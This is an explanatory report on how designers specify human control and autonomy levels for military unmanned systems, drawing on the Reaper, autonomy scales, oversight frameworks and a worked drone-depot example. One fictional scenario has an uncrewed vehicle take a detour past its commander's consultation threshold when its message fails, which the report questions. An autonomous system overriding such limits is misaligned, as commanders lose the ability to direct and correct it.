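# Specifying human control and autonomy levels in the design of military unmanned systems

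## What designers decide about human control of an unmanned system

An unmanned system is a vehicle with no crew aboard, together with its control station, data links, software and operators. Armed forces use such systems in the air, on land and at sea, for work ranging from watching a road to disarming bombs and striking targets. People direct all of them, but how much those people do varies a great deal, because designers and their military customers choose which tasks the machine performs alone, which need a person's approval, and how a person can step in. Autonomy here means that the machine performs a stated function, within set limits, without a person's input at that moment.

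The US Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper, a well-documented case, is a surveillance aircraft that also carries precision weapons. It has infrared and daylight cameras and a laser for marking targets. According to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Reaper* (2026), an official fact sheet, the usual crew sits in the continental United States and runs the entire mission over long-distance data links. A pilot flies the aircraft and a sensor operator works the cameras. The crew and the aircraft's software share at least seven functions, and the division of control can differ for each.

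| Function | With people in control | With the machine in control |
|---|---|---|
| Flying | A pilot moves stick and throttle | An autopilot holds height and speed, takes off and lands |
| Navigating | A pilot steers each leg | Software flies between waypoints or plans the route |
| Searching | An operator points the camera | Software sweeps the sensor over an area |
| Identifying | An analyst interprets the picture | Software labels objects and raises alerts |
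| Choosing a target | A commander or crew selects it | Software selects whatever fits a description |
| Firing | A crew member releases the weapon | The machine releases it with no further approval |
| Responding to a lost link | People can only set the response beforehand | The machine climbs, circles or flies home |

### One aircraft, several arrangements

Landing shows how much the human role in a single function can change. Every Reaper take-off and landing once needed a specialised crew at the airfield. In September 2018 the manufacturer, General Atomics, announced the first automated landing of the aircraft's Block 5 version (Ball, 2018, *US Air Force Reaper UAS Performs First Automated Landing*). According to Air Force Reserve Command's *MQ-9 Agile Combat Employment*, by July 2021 a test squadron in Nevada was landing Reapers at bases in New Mexico over a satellite link, and on one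 occasion it first surveyed the runway with the targeting camera. A spokesperson said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* that the flight still requires a human crew to keep it safe.

Firing has stayed manual. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) described the drones of the time as remotely piloted, with little automation and a person controlling any use of weapons. Because an aircraft can be fully automatic in landing and fully manual in firing, engineers' numbered scales of autonomy fit a single function better than a whole vehicle.

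Designers also decide what an unmanned aircraft does when its command link drops and when the link returns. Both kinds of rule applied in an accident at Kanoya Air Base in Japan on 22 August 2023. A Reaper pilot had planned an automatic landing but found the aircraft too high on the approach and landed by hand. Three seconds after touchdown the command link dropped. As programmed, the flight computer set full power and took the aircraft back into the air, while the pilot's throttle lever stayed at idle. The link came back six seconds after lift-off. Because the aircraft had been under manual control when the link failed, the engine reverted to the lever's idle setting. The Reaper stalled and hit the runway, causing a loss of $21.5 million.

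In the US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the investigating officer named the loss of the link and the crew's failure to carry out and check the go-around procedure as the causes. Reaper crews are supposed to match the throttle to the computer's setting or switch off the ground terminal so that the link cannot return at a bad moment. The officer did not list as a cause the rule that returned control to the throttle lever, which was at idle, when the link was restored. That rule was a design choice, and it does not apply in automatic flight, where control does not return to the lever when the link is restored.

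### Consent, exception and supervision

Much of the design work is deciding when the machine needs an operator's permission to act. Olson and Wuennenberg's *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft* uses the example of an unmanned aircraft that must avoid a collision. Under management by consent, the software proposes an avoiding manoeuvre, and the aircraft does not act until the operator approves. Under management by exception, the machine acts unless a person stops it. In the paper's example, the aircraft begins the manoeuvre at once and the operator can intervene afterwards, though other designs might first allow a few seconds for a veto.

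Olson and Wuennenberg thought that management by exception might demand more of the operator than management by consent. Consent requires enough information and time to judge the proposal, and they cite research suggesting that both may be hard to provide under time pressure. Exception removes the approval step, but the operator has to notice what the machine is doing, work out why, and have a quick way to stop it.

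The two arrangements also fail differently when the communication link breaks. A machine that needs an operator's consent will not act, while one that acts unless an operator objects will go ahead with nobody able to stop it. Most people would prefer the first failure for weapons release, but in collision avoidance it leads to a collision. The designer therefore has to consider each function separately rather than apply a general preference for more or less human control.

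Supervisory control covers the operator's whole job of directing and monitoring automation instead of steering by hand. To reroute an aircraft, for example, the operator enters new waypoints, and the computer works out how to move the control surfaces. Olson and Wuennenberg, following the engineer Thomas Sheridan, list five parts of this job: planning, instructing the automation, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Supervisory control can be used with either permission rule.

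A pilot flying by hand watches attitude and airspeed, while a supervisor needs displays that show which mode the automation is in and what goal it is pursuing. Aircraft also differ in how the operator can intervene. Predator, the Reaper's predecessor, had a stick and rudder, whereas the high-altitude Global Hawk offered only limited manual control. If an operator cannot change the rate of descent in time to miss another aircraft, the unmanned aircraft may need to detect the danger and act on it by itself.

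Horowitz and Scharre set three conditions for meaningful human control of a weapon. The operator must make an informed and conscious decision, and must have enough information about the target, weapon and context to judge that the action is lawful. The third condition is that the weapon is designed and tested, and the operator trained, so that control is effective, which takes work years before anyone fires. An "approve" button does not by itself meet these conditions. The operator need not see the target directly. Horowitz and Scharre consider that a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range still has meaningful control, despite relying wholly on sensors and computers.

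### Where a weapons programme settles control

A programme broadly moves from a statement of need to a concept of operations, then to requirements, design, testing, fielding and upgrades. The stages overlap, and in wartime some of them hardly happen. Every stage involves decisions about human control. Assaad and Hepworth (2025) argue more generally that decisions across the whole lifecycle shape military systems that use AI. The engineering body IEEE has built a framework on the same idea, *A Framework for Human Decision-Making*.

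At the first stage a service states what it needs to be able to do, for instance to watch a stretch of road for a full day. It can also make a large decision about human control without noticing, because the idea of an aircraft includes a crew and its tasks. The Defense Science Board, a committee of independent advisers to the US defence secretary, reviewed the American programmes in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It found that designers had mostly moved an onboard crew's tasks to the ground, at the far end of a data link, which often resulted in cumbersome controls and brittle operations.

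In August 2025 the Pentagon's leaders ordered an end to the joint requirements process and returned the work of defining military needs to the individual services after 22 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. The Department of War followed in November with a memorandum, *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), whose stated aim is faster fielding.

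The concept of operations describes who will use the system, for what, where and under what rules. When planners put the Reaper's crew on another continent, they made the aircraft dependent on its link, so its response to losing that link became critical. The number of patrols also matters. The Defense Science Board traced how planners' expectations for drones grew from 20 round-the-clock patrols to 85, more than the designers had provided for. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support one patrol.

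Requirements turn this description into statements that a contractor must meet and a tester can check. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) catalogues the risks to consider before handing a decision to a machine, as a first step in turning policy and ethical principles into such requirements. Their wording matters, because a contractor could meet the requirement "The aircraft shall recover from a lost link" with or without the rule that commanded idle throttle at Kanoya. If a requirement doesn't specify who acts, an engineer decides, or existing software determines it by default.

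Designers turn function allocation, the division of tasks between person and machine, into displays and code. The Defense Science Board found that designers had in many cases made these allocations "implicitly", without examining how they would affect users or staffing costs. Effort had gone first to the vehicle and second to the control station, with limited attention to autonomy.

Testing should catch problems that designers overlooked. Yet as of 2012, the Board reported, no unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before its release to the field, because urgent wartime needs had pushed prototypes into service. Those wars are over, but programmes now face other pressures to move quickly. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found growing use of acquisition routes that aim to finish rapid prototyping or fielding within five years, and some programmes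 had entered them with technologies that need longer. A shorter schedule may bring operators' complaints to the designers sooner, but it may also leave no time to act on them.

After a system is fielded, its crews make some of the design decisions. Troops in Iraq and Afghanistan often first learned to use unmanned systems in combat, and they found uses that the developers had not foreseen. The most consequential change was arming the Predator, which had been a surveillance aircraft. Crews also write procedures to work around awkward features of the machine, as Reaper crews do when they match the throttle during a lost link.

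Designers revisit the division of tasks between operator and machine when they upgrade a system. The Reaper gained automatic take-off and landing through an upgrade, although the Defense Science Board had already listed this in 2012 among proven capabilities that the services underused. The Board estimated that automating these two tasks could save 30% of the cost of operating the Predator.

### Trust, reliance and acceptance

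The word "trust" is used for several different things, including an operator's attitude to automation and the operator's reliance on it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, whether the operator lets the automation act or overrides it. The two often go together, but an operator may trust an autopilot and still lack the time to engage it, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

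Acceptance is operators' and commanders' willingness to adopt a system and keep using it. It depends on more than trust. A commander may welcome a bomb-disposal robot because it keeps soldiers away from the bomb, while the soldier operating it doubts that it will do the job. Still, the Defense Science Board counted operators' lack of trust among the main barriers to wider use of autonomy.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities, which leads people to misuse it, and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them, which leads people to leave good automation unused. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators distrusted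 automated controllers and rejected them, losing much of the benefit.

People who are inclined to trust automation can still calibrate their trust well. In one experiment that Lee and See review, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. The result surprised researchers. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine they are using.

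An operator can trust a whole system or only part of it. A Reaper pilot might reasonably trust the automatic landing on a good approach but distrust the same aircraft's data link, and an operator who makes such distinctions is more likely to rely on each function when that reliance is warranted. Krause (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, warns that designers may invite overtrust if they give wide freedom to a machine of modest competence, and that a capable machine given too little freedom goes underused.

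### Three claims and the evidence for them

Most advice on designing military unmanned systems assumes that designers can specify human control in advance, function by function. The Defense Science Board shared this assumption and urged programmes to state explicitly which functions they assign to humans and which to machines, but its own account of drones in combat describes many uses that nobody had specified.

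The second claim is that control is difficult to change once a system exists. The Reaper's automatic landing is evidence against any strong version of this claim. The Board expected software upgrades to be cheaper and more frequent than hardware changes, provided the software's structure allowed for them. It also noted that on many deployed systems the government could turn only to the original contractor for changes.

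The third claim is that how designers specify control affects whether operators trust and accept the system. This effect is the hardest to isolate, because reliability, training and reputation also affect trust.

No single kind of evidence can decide all three claims. Theory supplies distinctions and predictions but no measurements. Engineering analysis can trace a control requirement back to a mission, at least on paper. Official documents, such as the US directive on autonomy in weapons, establish what a programme must do but not whether it did it. Laboratory experiments can change one feature of an interface while holding the rest constant, but usually in conditions unlike those of military service. Accident investigations cover real crews and machines, but only when something went wrong. The best source for the second claim is programme records, which can show when changes were made and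 what they cost but may not separate a control change from many others. Flight trials, interviews and surveys provide the most direct evidence about the people whose trust is in question. When Krause reviewed that evidence in 2021, there was little research on trust in autonomous systems within the armed forces.

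## Theory: scales of autonomy and the division of tasks between person and machine

Engineers have tried since the 1970s to put the division of work between a person and a machine on a scale. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors, for jobs such as finding and recovering an object. Divers were already working near the limits of safe depth, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do the work alone, so the practical course was to give part of the job to a computer and leave the rest to a person at the surface. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels describe how large the computer's part is.

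| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out the job once a person hands it over | All the planning and deciding |
| 2 | Works out the options | Choosing among them |
| 3 | Works out the options and suggests one | Following the suggestion or not |
| 4 | Selects an action | Carrying it out or not |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
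| 6 | Selects an action and gives plenty of warning before acting | Stopping it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports afterwards | Reading the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports if its program judges that the person should know | Whatever the report allows |
| 10 | Also determines whether to do the job at all | Nothing assured |

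Level 5 is management by consent, and level 6 is management by exception. The scale measures more than one thing. From level 1 to level 6, the choice of action passes from the person to the computer, while the later steps from 7 to 9 only reduce how much the computer must report. Some arrangements fall between levels. In Olson and Wuennenberg's collision example, the aircraft swerves at once and the operator can take over halfway through. The operator therefore gets more than a report afterwards, but cannot stop the manoeuvre before it starts.

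### One drone on two scales

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, kept the idea of levels but divided each task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can set each stage anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. The ten-step list suits the decision stage best, since a step such as "suggests one option" hardly applies to a camera.

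The MQ-9 Reaper is rated quite differently on the two schemes. Such ratings are judgements, and another engineer might place some of these entries a step higher or lower.

| Reaper task | Ten-level scale | Acquiring | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic landing | About 6 | High: instruments fix the aircraft's position | High: software computes the error from the planned path | Mostly machine: software picks the corrections, but the crew can abandon the landing | High |
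| Missile strike | 1 | Shared: an operator points the camera | Low: people interpret the picture | Low: people choose the target | Shared: a person fires, and the missile steers itself |
| Response to a lost link | 7 or above | High: the aircraft detects the loss | Low: software registers the loss but not its cause | Preset by people before the flight | High |

On the single scale, one flight can include tasks at level 6, level 1 and level 7 or above. Their average would be close to level 5, management by consent, which describes none of these tasks.

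The single scale can also miss a change within a task. Suppose an upgrade adds software that labels vehicles in the Reaper's video. The crew still chooses the target and fires, so the strike stays at level 1, but a four-stage profile records that the software now does much of the analysis. This change matters because a crew that relies on the labels may attack something the software misidentified.

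Neither scheme describes a lost link well. When the signal drops, the aircraft carries out a response that people chose during design or mission planning, so it makes no real decision. Both schemes describe who does what during a task, and have no way to represent someone who chose the response months earlier.

Parasuraman and colleagues intended their model to help designers choose what to automate. They proposed judging a design first by its effects on people (mental workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skill), and then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision. Their premise was that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. For example, a crew that no longer lands the aircraft has less to do on the approach, but it also gets less practice for when it must land by hand.

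The stages are less separate than they appear in the model. A sensor operator points the camera at places that already look suspicious, so analysis guides information acquisition as well as following it. Automating one stage will usually affect the stages next to it.

### Three axes and a single score

By 2003 several American agencies, including the Air Force Research Laboratory and an Army science panel, had drawn up their own levels of autonomy. That July, a volunteer group of government specialists and contractors began meeting to develop a common scheme. The *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2004) from NIST, the US government's measurement institute, sets out the terms they agreed on. The first customer for the work was Future Combat Systems, a large Army modernisation programme.

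ALFUS rates an unmanned system on three axes: mission complexity, environmental difficulty, and how much help the system needs from people. Environmental difficulty covers terrain, weather and enemy threat. The 2004 document calls the third axis the level of human-robot interaction, and later versions call it human independence. Because all three axes count, a robot that drives alone across an empty test range may rate below one that needs an occasional correction in a ruined city.

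Human independence is hard to reduce to a single figure, because a vehicle that rarely needs its operator may still need a lot of work from its mechanic. NIST distinguishes a supervisor who follows the mission, a teammate who works alongside the robot, an operator who guides it and a mechanic who repairs it. One person can fill several of these roles, and several people can share one.

The framework has a detailed model, with many measures along the three axes, and a summary model that condenses them into a scale from 0 or 1 up to 10. The summary is the convenient version for a briefing or a budget line, and it is where the trouble starts. A simple way to combine the axes is a weighted average:

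*S* = *aM* + *bE* + *cH*

Here *M*, *E* and *H* are the scores for mission, environment and human independence, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. Suppose one robot does simple patrols in a ruined city and scores 3 for mission, 8 for environment and 5 for human independence. Another does complicated surveys in open desert and scores 8, 2 and 5. With equal weights, the city robot scores higher overall, 5.3 to 5.0. If mission has a weight of one half and the other two have a quarter each, the desert robot scores higher, 5.75 to 4.75. The ranking therefore depends on the weights, and no engineering principle determines which weights are right.

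Averaging also assumes that the steps are equal in size, but on a ranked scale the gap between 2 and 3 may be far smaller than the gap between 7 and 8. The problem is worse when a customer demands a minimum score. A contractor whose robot is poor at avoiding obstacles could make up the points by removing an approval step, even though that step may have been what the customer wanted most.

An ALFUS level also means something different from a level on Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale. NIST defines an ALFUS level as an index of a system's capability to perform autonomous missions, while the 1978 scale describes how a person and a computer divide a decision. A Reaper that can land itself has that capability even when its pilot lands it by hand. Someone who reads "level 6" in a specification needs to know which scale it refers to.

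### The Defense Science Board's case against levels

In 2012 the Defense Science Board reviewed many of the autonomy-level schemes that the Pentagon had paid for and advised the department to abandon them. Its main complaint was that levels lead designers to focus on the computer, when they should be designing the collaboration between the computer and its operator. A programme that aims for a given level builds the functions listed for it, but may neglect the displays and tools that let an operator confirm that the machine is doing the right thing. The armed forces then need extra people to fill the gaps, and operators do not trust the system.

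The Board also objected that levels imply distinct steps, when in its view autonomy runs continuously from full human control to distant oversight. It pointed out that a vehicle performs many functions at once, some with a person closely involved and others without, so it can be at several levels at the same time. The division of functions between person and machine may also change during the mission.

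The Board was fairly mild in its criticism of Sheridan's own work. It regarded the work as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, which others had turned into a series of levels for developers to advance through. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

The objection about several levels at once rules out giving a whole vehicle a single number, but not rating one function at one moment, which is what the scale was for. The objection about distinct steps is weaker than it looks, because some permissions do come in steps. For example, a weapon either can or cannot fire without an operator's approval. The claim that levels make engineers neglect the operator is empirical, but the Board based it on what its members had seen of military programmes and did not compare programmes that used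 levels with programmes that did not.

### Three views of a design

The Board proposed a framework in place of levels, and wanted programmes to examine every design from three views before approving it.

The command echelon view covers everyone who uses the system, from the pilot and sensor operator to the team leader and mission commander. Most automation in 2012 served the people closest to the vehicle. Commanders' staffs still matched dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand, a task the Board thought well suited to planning software.

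The mission phase view divides the work into preparation, execution and return. Before take-off, software can help plan the route, and people can set limits on what the machine may do later. During the mission, software can watch for signs that part of the plan is out of date. At the end, it can land the vehicle and sort the data. The Board found that most effort had gone into the middle of a mission, when events follow the plan.

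The system trade-off view deals with what a new autonomous function may cost elsewhere. The Board named five trade-offs.

| Trade-off | What the designer balances | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Best performance in expected conditions against coping with surprises | The system becomes brittle |
| Plans | Following a plan efficiently against checking that it still fits | The machine carries on with the wrong plan |
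| Impact | Concentrating decisions in one unit against spreading them over several | Coordination takes too many people |
| Perspectives | Local detail against the wide picture | Data swamp the users and slow their decisions |
| Responsibility | Short-term goals against long-term ones | Cooperation breaks down and units shift blame |

(One short list in the Board's report gives the definitions of impact and perspectives the wrong way round, but its table and its examples agree.)

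The Predator illustrates the trade-off over perspectives. It collected so much data that the armed forces needed 30% more analysts to sort through it, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. Better cameras alone would have made this problem worse. The aircraft could have moved up a level on a chart of autonomy levels without keeping the people it served any better informed.

Responsibility is the vaguest of the five. Murphy and Shields (2012), the study's two chairs, clarify it slightly in their slides on the results, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, by listing "gaps between responsibility and authority" among the consequences of unmanned systems. Such a gap exists when commanders hold an operator responsible for a machine that the operator cannot effectively direct.

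The framework identifies the trade-offs a designer should examine but provides no way to measure them. Murphy and Shields called for new methods of quantifying trade-offs, resilience and the overhead of coordination, and the Board wanted a formal measure of brittleness. Without such measures, two engineers can agree that a design trades resilience for speed and still disagree about whether the loss of resilience is acceptable. The Board also recommended keeping the autonomy software separate from the vehicle, so that programmes can upgrade one without replacing the other.

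### Designing for interdependence

The Board still described design as the allocation of functions to people and computers. In the early 2010s Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues questioned whether design should begin by dividing tasks. Their alternative, coactive design, starts from interdependence, meaning how the person and the machine depend on each other during a shared activity. Some of this dependence is unavoidable, as when a robot cannot recognise a door handle and a person has to point it out. Some is optional, as when a robot can cross rubble alone but does it more reliably if an operator can warn it about a loose slab.

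Coactive design turns these relationships into three requirements. Each party must be able to observe the other's relevant state (observability), anticipate the other's actions (predictability) and influence them (directability). The requirements apply in both directions, so the machine may also need information about what its operator is doing.

The Reaper accident at Kanoya shows how considering interdependence differs from assigning a level of autonomy. A designer who only divides the task can specify that the computer controls the throttle without a link and the pilot controls it with one. At Kanoya, control passed to the pilot as that rule required when the link returned, but the engine dropped to idle and the aircraft crashed. A designer who considers interdependence would also examine the handover, including whether the crew could see which throttle setting would apply on reconnection,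 whether they expected the change, and whether they could delay it.

The weakness of coactive design is that it depends heavily on communication. An operator can observe and direct a machine at every point only if a link carries the necessary data, and an enemy will try to jam that link. Water also blocks most radio signals, so a submerged vehicle may be out of contact for long periods. The designer of such a vehicle has to decide in advance what it does alone, which is a return to function allocation. Coactive design can still improve the preparation before contact ends and the handover when it resumes.

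### Why levels survive

The Pentagon never entirely gave up levels of autonomy. One reason to keep them is that law and policy need thresholds. An official has to know whether a proposed weapon falls under a rule, and saying that its autonomy depends on the mission phase does not settle that. Jeffrey Caton's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a paper for the U.S. Army War College, sets out the categories in the Pentagon's directive on the subject: semi-autonomous, human-supervised and autonomous. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

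Like the numbered scales, these categories are difficult to apply to a whole system. Caton draws them with overlapping borders because subsystems may operate in different modes during a mission. He also quotes a Pentagon rule of thumb that an aircraft under remote control is not autonomous, then gives a counterexample in which an operator steers the sensor by remote control while the autopilot flies the aircraft. The categories work better for a single function such as engaging a target, which is the function specified in the directive's definition.

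Named levels also give researchers a simple way to describe what differed between groups of participants in an experiment, and to repeat the experiment elsewhere. For a long time, researchers treated automation as a choice between two conditions, with either the person or the machine doing the task. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment that used a set of intermediate levels instead.

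The third use is in contracts, where a level is at best a start. It names only the kind of arrangement, and engineering analysis has to supply the rest. "The aircraft shall not release a weapon until the operator approves" is level 5 for one function, and a tester can check it. Level 6 gives the operator "plenty of time" to stop an action, which a tester cannot check until someone specifies the number of seconds. The contract must also state what happens if the operator's display freezes or the link fails during that time.

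### Control before the moment of use

Every scheme so far mainly describes the division of labour while a system is operating. A person can have the final say at that moment and still decide very little. In *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, Umbrello (2021) discusses a case that Merel Ekelhof used to show how an air strike works. A fighter pilot sets out on a cloudy night in heavy rain to bomb a military compound with GPS-guided weapons. Other people have already identified the compound, fixed its coordinates, estimated the harm to civilians, and chosen the bombs and aim points. The pilot flies to where the bombs can reach the target. The onboard computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot agrees. Because of the weather, the pilot may see neither the target nor the result.

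This is management by consent, because a human fires the weapon. Umbrello nevertheless holds that the pilot's control is not meaningful enough, since the pilot does not fully understand the situation. Horowitz and Scharre, by contrast, judged that a pilot who fires beyond visual range does have meaningful enough control. Umbrello looks instead to the military organisation, whose planners and lawyers made most of the important choices.

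People also exercise control through the design of the weapon. Umbrello relies on two conditions from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people responsible for it. The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them to account for its effects. A commander with an off switch may fail the tracing condition, because they can stop the machine without understanding why it acts, while a designer of the same machine might satisfy it.

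Umbrello joins the two accounts. In his view, planners should tell designers what a lawful mission requires, and designers should tell planners what the weapon can be relied on to do. In practice, this means putting operational planners on design teams. If both conditions hold, he argues, even a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human involvement is under meaningful human control, and greater autonomy might even increase that control. He says he is not advocating such weapons.

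The argument is strongest for a fixed compound that planners have studied for days. Umbrello concedes that weapons on the ground will often meet changing situations that planners could not settle beforehand, and he suggests that bans should distinguish between types of weapon. Another difficulty is that the tracing condition requires only one person who understands what the system can do and what effects it might have. The designer understands the machine but doesn't know who is in the compound on the night of the attack, while the commander may know this without understanding the machine. The condition can be met even if nobody combines the two kinds of knowledge before the attack.

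### From control to command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the idea of meaningful human control, which they take to mean that an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene in what it does. Drawing on earlier work, they identify four common elements in its definitions: a trained and well-informed operator, a way to intervene in time, a predictable and well-tested machine, and accountability throughout the machine's life. They object that an enemy can cut the link on which intervention depends, and that waiting for a person sacrifices the speed that made autonomy attractive. The United Nations group of government experts on autonomous weapons has also changed its language, and now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

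The model for human command is mission command, which has roots in the Prussian army. The commander states the purpose of an operation, its limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues propose extending this to machines, though they do not claim that every part of the doctrine carries over. Mutual trust does not, because a commander can have confidence in a machine but the machine cannot return it.

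Their example is a fictional evacuation. A soldier lies badly wounded, enemy missiles keep helicopters away, and the commander gives the task to an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle's software offers three routes, and the commander picks the middle one for its balance of speed and cover. The order puts concealment ahead of speed. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. When dust makes the vehicle more visible, it slows down, which adds 2–3% and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7%, so the vehicle messages the commander. The message doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour at once. The commander approves the detour partway through.

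Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as disciplined initiative, as a good human subordinate might show, and it may well have been right for the wounded soldier. But the commander had set a threshold for consultation, and the vehicle crossed it alone because nobody could answer, a case the order didn't cover. Whoever programmed the response to a failed message made the most important choice of the journey, much as the designers of the Reaper's lost-link rules did. If the vehicle had been armed and the threshold had governed whom it could shoot at, few commanders would want it to gain authority because a radio failed.

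Human command therefore depends on decisions made during design, just as control does. The authors accept much of this. They want designers to build in constraints and preferences that match a commander's legal and ethical limits, and they regard checking that a machine works within them as an open problem. They worry, too, about how soldiers will interpret a machine that appears to act on its own initiative. For example, a supply vehicle might follow the platoon sergeant everywhere because of a quirk in its training, and the platoon might take this for affection.

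### What argument can settle without data

Some of these disputes can be settled without experiments. One counterexample is enough to show that a whole aircraft has no single level of autonomy, and experimental results cannot change the arithmetic of a weighted score. Reading an order carefully can reveal a missing rule before anyone builds the vehicle. Theory can also help experimenters choose what to vary. Parasuraman and colleagues' model, for instance, gives reason to test whether automated analysis leads crews into different errors from automated action.

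Theory cannot supply quantities such as the time an operator needs to stop a bad decision, which may be two seconds or two minutes, depending on the display, the task and how many other vehicles need attention. Theories can also predict opposite effects. Automating another stage of a task should lighten the operator's work, but it may also make the machine harder to follow, so that checking it takes more effort than the automation saved. Both effects can occur in the same design, and only measurement can show which is larger.

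Even a good measurement of human control does not settle how much is needed. If an experiment found that operators stop nine out of ten wrong attacks, the people who would be accountable for the tenth would still have to judge whether that is enough control over a weapon.

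## Engineering analysis: turning a mission into control requirements

Engineering analysis puts provisional figures on quantities that theory leaves open, such as how many seconds an operator needs to judge a target, and then turns those figures into requirements that a tester can check. The example used here, including its figures, is invented. An army wants armed patrol drones to guard a remote supply depot, and its planners would like one operator to supervise six of them.

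### From the mission to a list of tasks

In the planners' draft concept of operations, six drones circle the depot day and night, watch the approach roads and stop any attacking vehicle before it reaches the gate. The operator works from a base several hundred kilometres away. Even this short description implies that the operator will depend on a satellite link and can give each drone only limited attention.

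The draft doesn't say what happens when the division of work has to change. Webb and Hunt (2026), writing mainly about search and rescue in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, want a concept of operations to state when the level of autonomy will change, especially if the machine triggers the change. They also want robots to refer moral dilemmas to a person, such as whether to keep watching a building or help evacuate a civilian. At the depot, a drone following a suspicious truck may pass a burning car with people inside, so the planners should decide beforehand who may break off the pursuit.

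Task analysis then breaks the operator's work into pieces small enough to design for. In *Human Factor Challenges of Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, Hobbs and Shively split monitoring a civil aircraft's control link into subtasks, such as confirming that the link is with the correct aircraft, and ask what information and controls each subtask needs. At the depot, deciding whether to engage a vehicle splits into finding it in the picture, judging whether it is attacking, looking for bystanders, checking the rules, and approving or refusing. To look for bystanders, the operator needs both a wide view and a close one, and a quick way to switch between them.

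Hobbs and Shively acknowledge that this analysis is circular, because the list of human tasks depends on the function allocation, which nobody has settled yet. They avoid this problem by adopting the US aviation regulator's assumptions, including that every aircraft has a pilot in command who can take control at any time in normal operations. A weapons programme has to supply its own assumptions. The depot's planners begin with the assumption that only a person may approve the release of a weapon.

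Much of the detail has to come from people who do similar work. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) wrote the method in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* because designers of operational systems rarely used the published research. The analyst interviews experienced staff, sorts the notes by theme, and uses them to adapt a set of general requirements to the system at hand. The guide recommends at least three to five people in each role, so a depot study covering operators, commanders and maintainers needs at least nine interviews. The interviewer begins by describing the planned autonomy, because nobody has yet guarded this depot with six armed drones and the experts can only reason from the nearest job they know.

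### Dividing the work by phase

The designers can now allocate functions, and they do it separately for each phase of the flight.

| Phase | Drone's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Proposes routes, checks fuel and weapons | Approves routes, sets no-fire areas and the response to a lost link |
| Patrol | Flies, keeps clear of other drones, scans the roads | Checks alerts, changes routes |
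| Possible attack | Tracks the vehicle, shows why it raised the alert and how much time is left | Judges whether this is an attack |
| Engagement | Aims and waits | Approves or refuses each release |
| Return | Flies home, lands, hands over its log | Reports faults and odd behaviour |

Husar and Stracener, in *Autonomous System Reference Framework and Early Design Decisions*, propose a way to compare such concepts early in design. They represent human interaction and machine automation as the two components of a vector, whose length must reach the minimum the mission requires. The diagram may help with staffing, but it cannot replace the table, because two designs with the same human and machine totals can differ in who approves a shot.

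The patrol phase may be the worst part of the job, although it looks harmless in the table. In *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Frizell and Weir (2024) find that a 1951 list of human and machine strengths is still largely valid. People improvise and exercise judgement well, but they are poor at watching a repetitive process for hours. Frizell and Weir describe how a designer can accidentally create a watching job by automating two posts and assigning one person to monitor both.

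They go further and advise against any warship system in which the automation is in charge and a person must take over when it reaches its limits. A driverless car can plan a handover before it leaves the roads it can manage. A warship may be damaged in battle without warning, and the operator must then take over while out of practice and without understanding how the situation arose. The depot resembles the warship more than the car. Following this advice strictly would end the project, but a weaker version is still useful, which is that safety should never depend on a sudden takeover. If the operator does not respond, the drone holds its fire and keeps watching.

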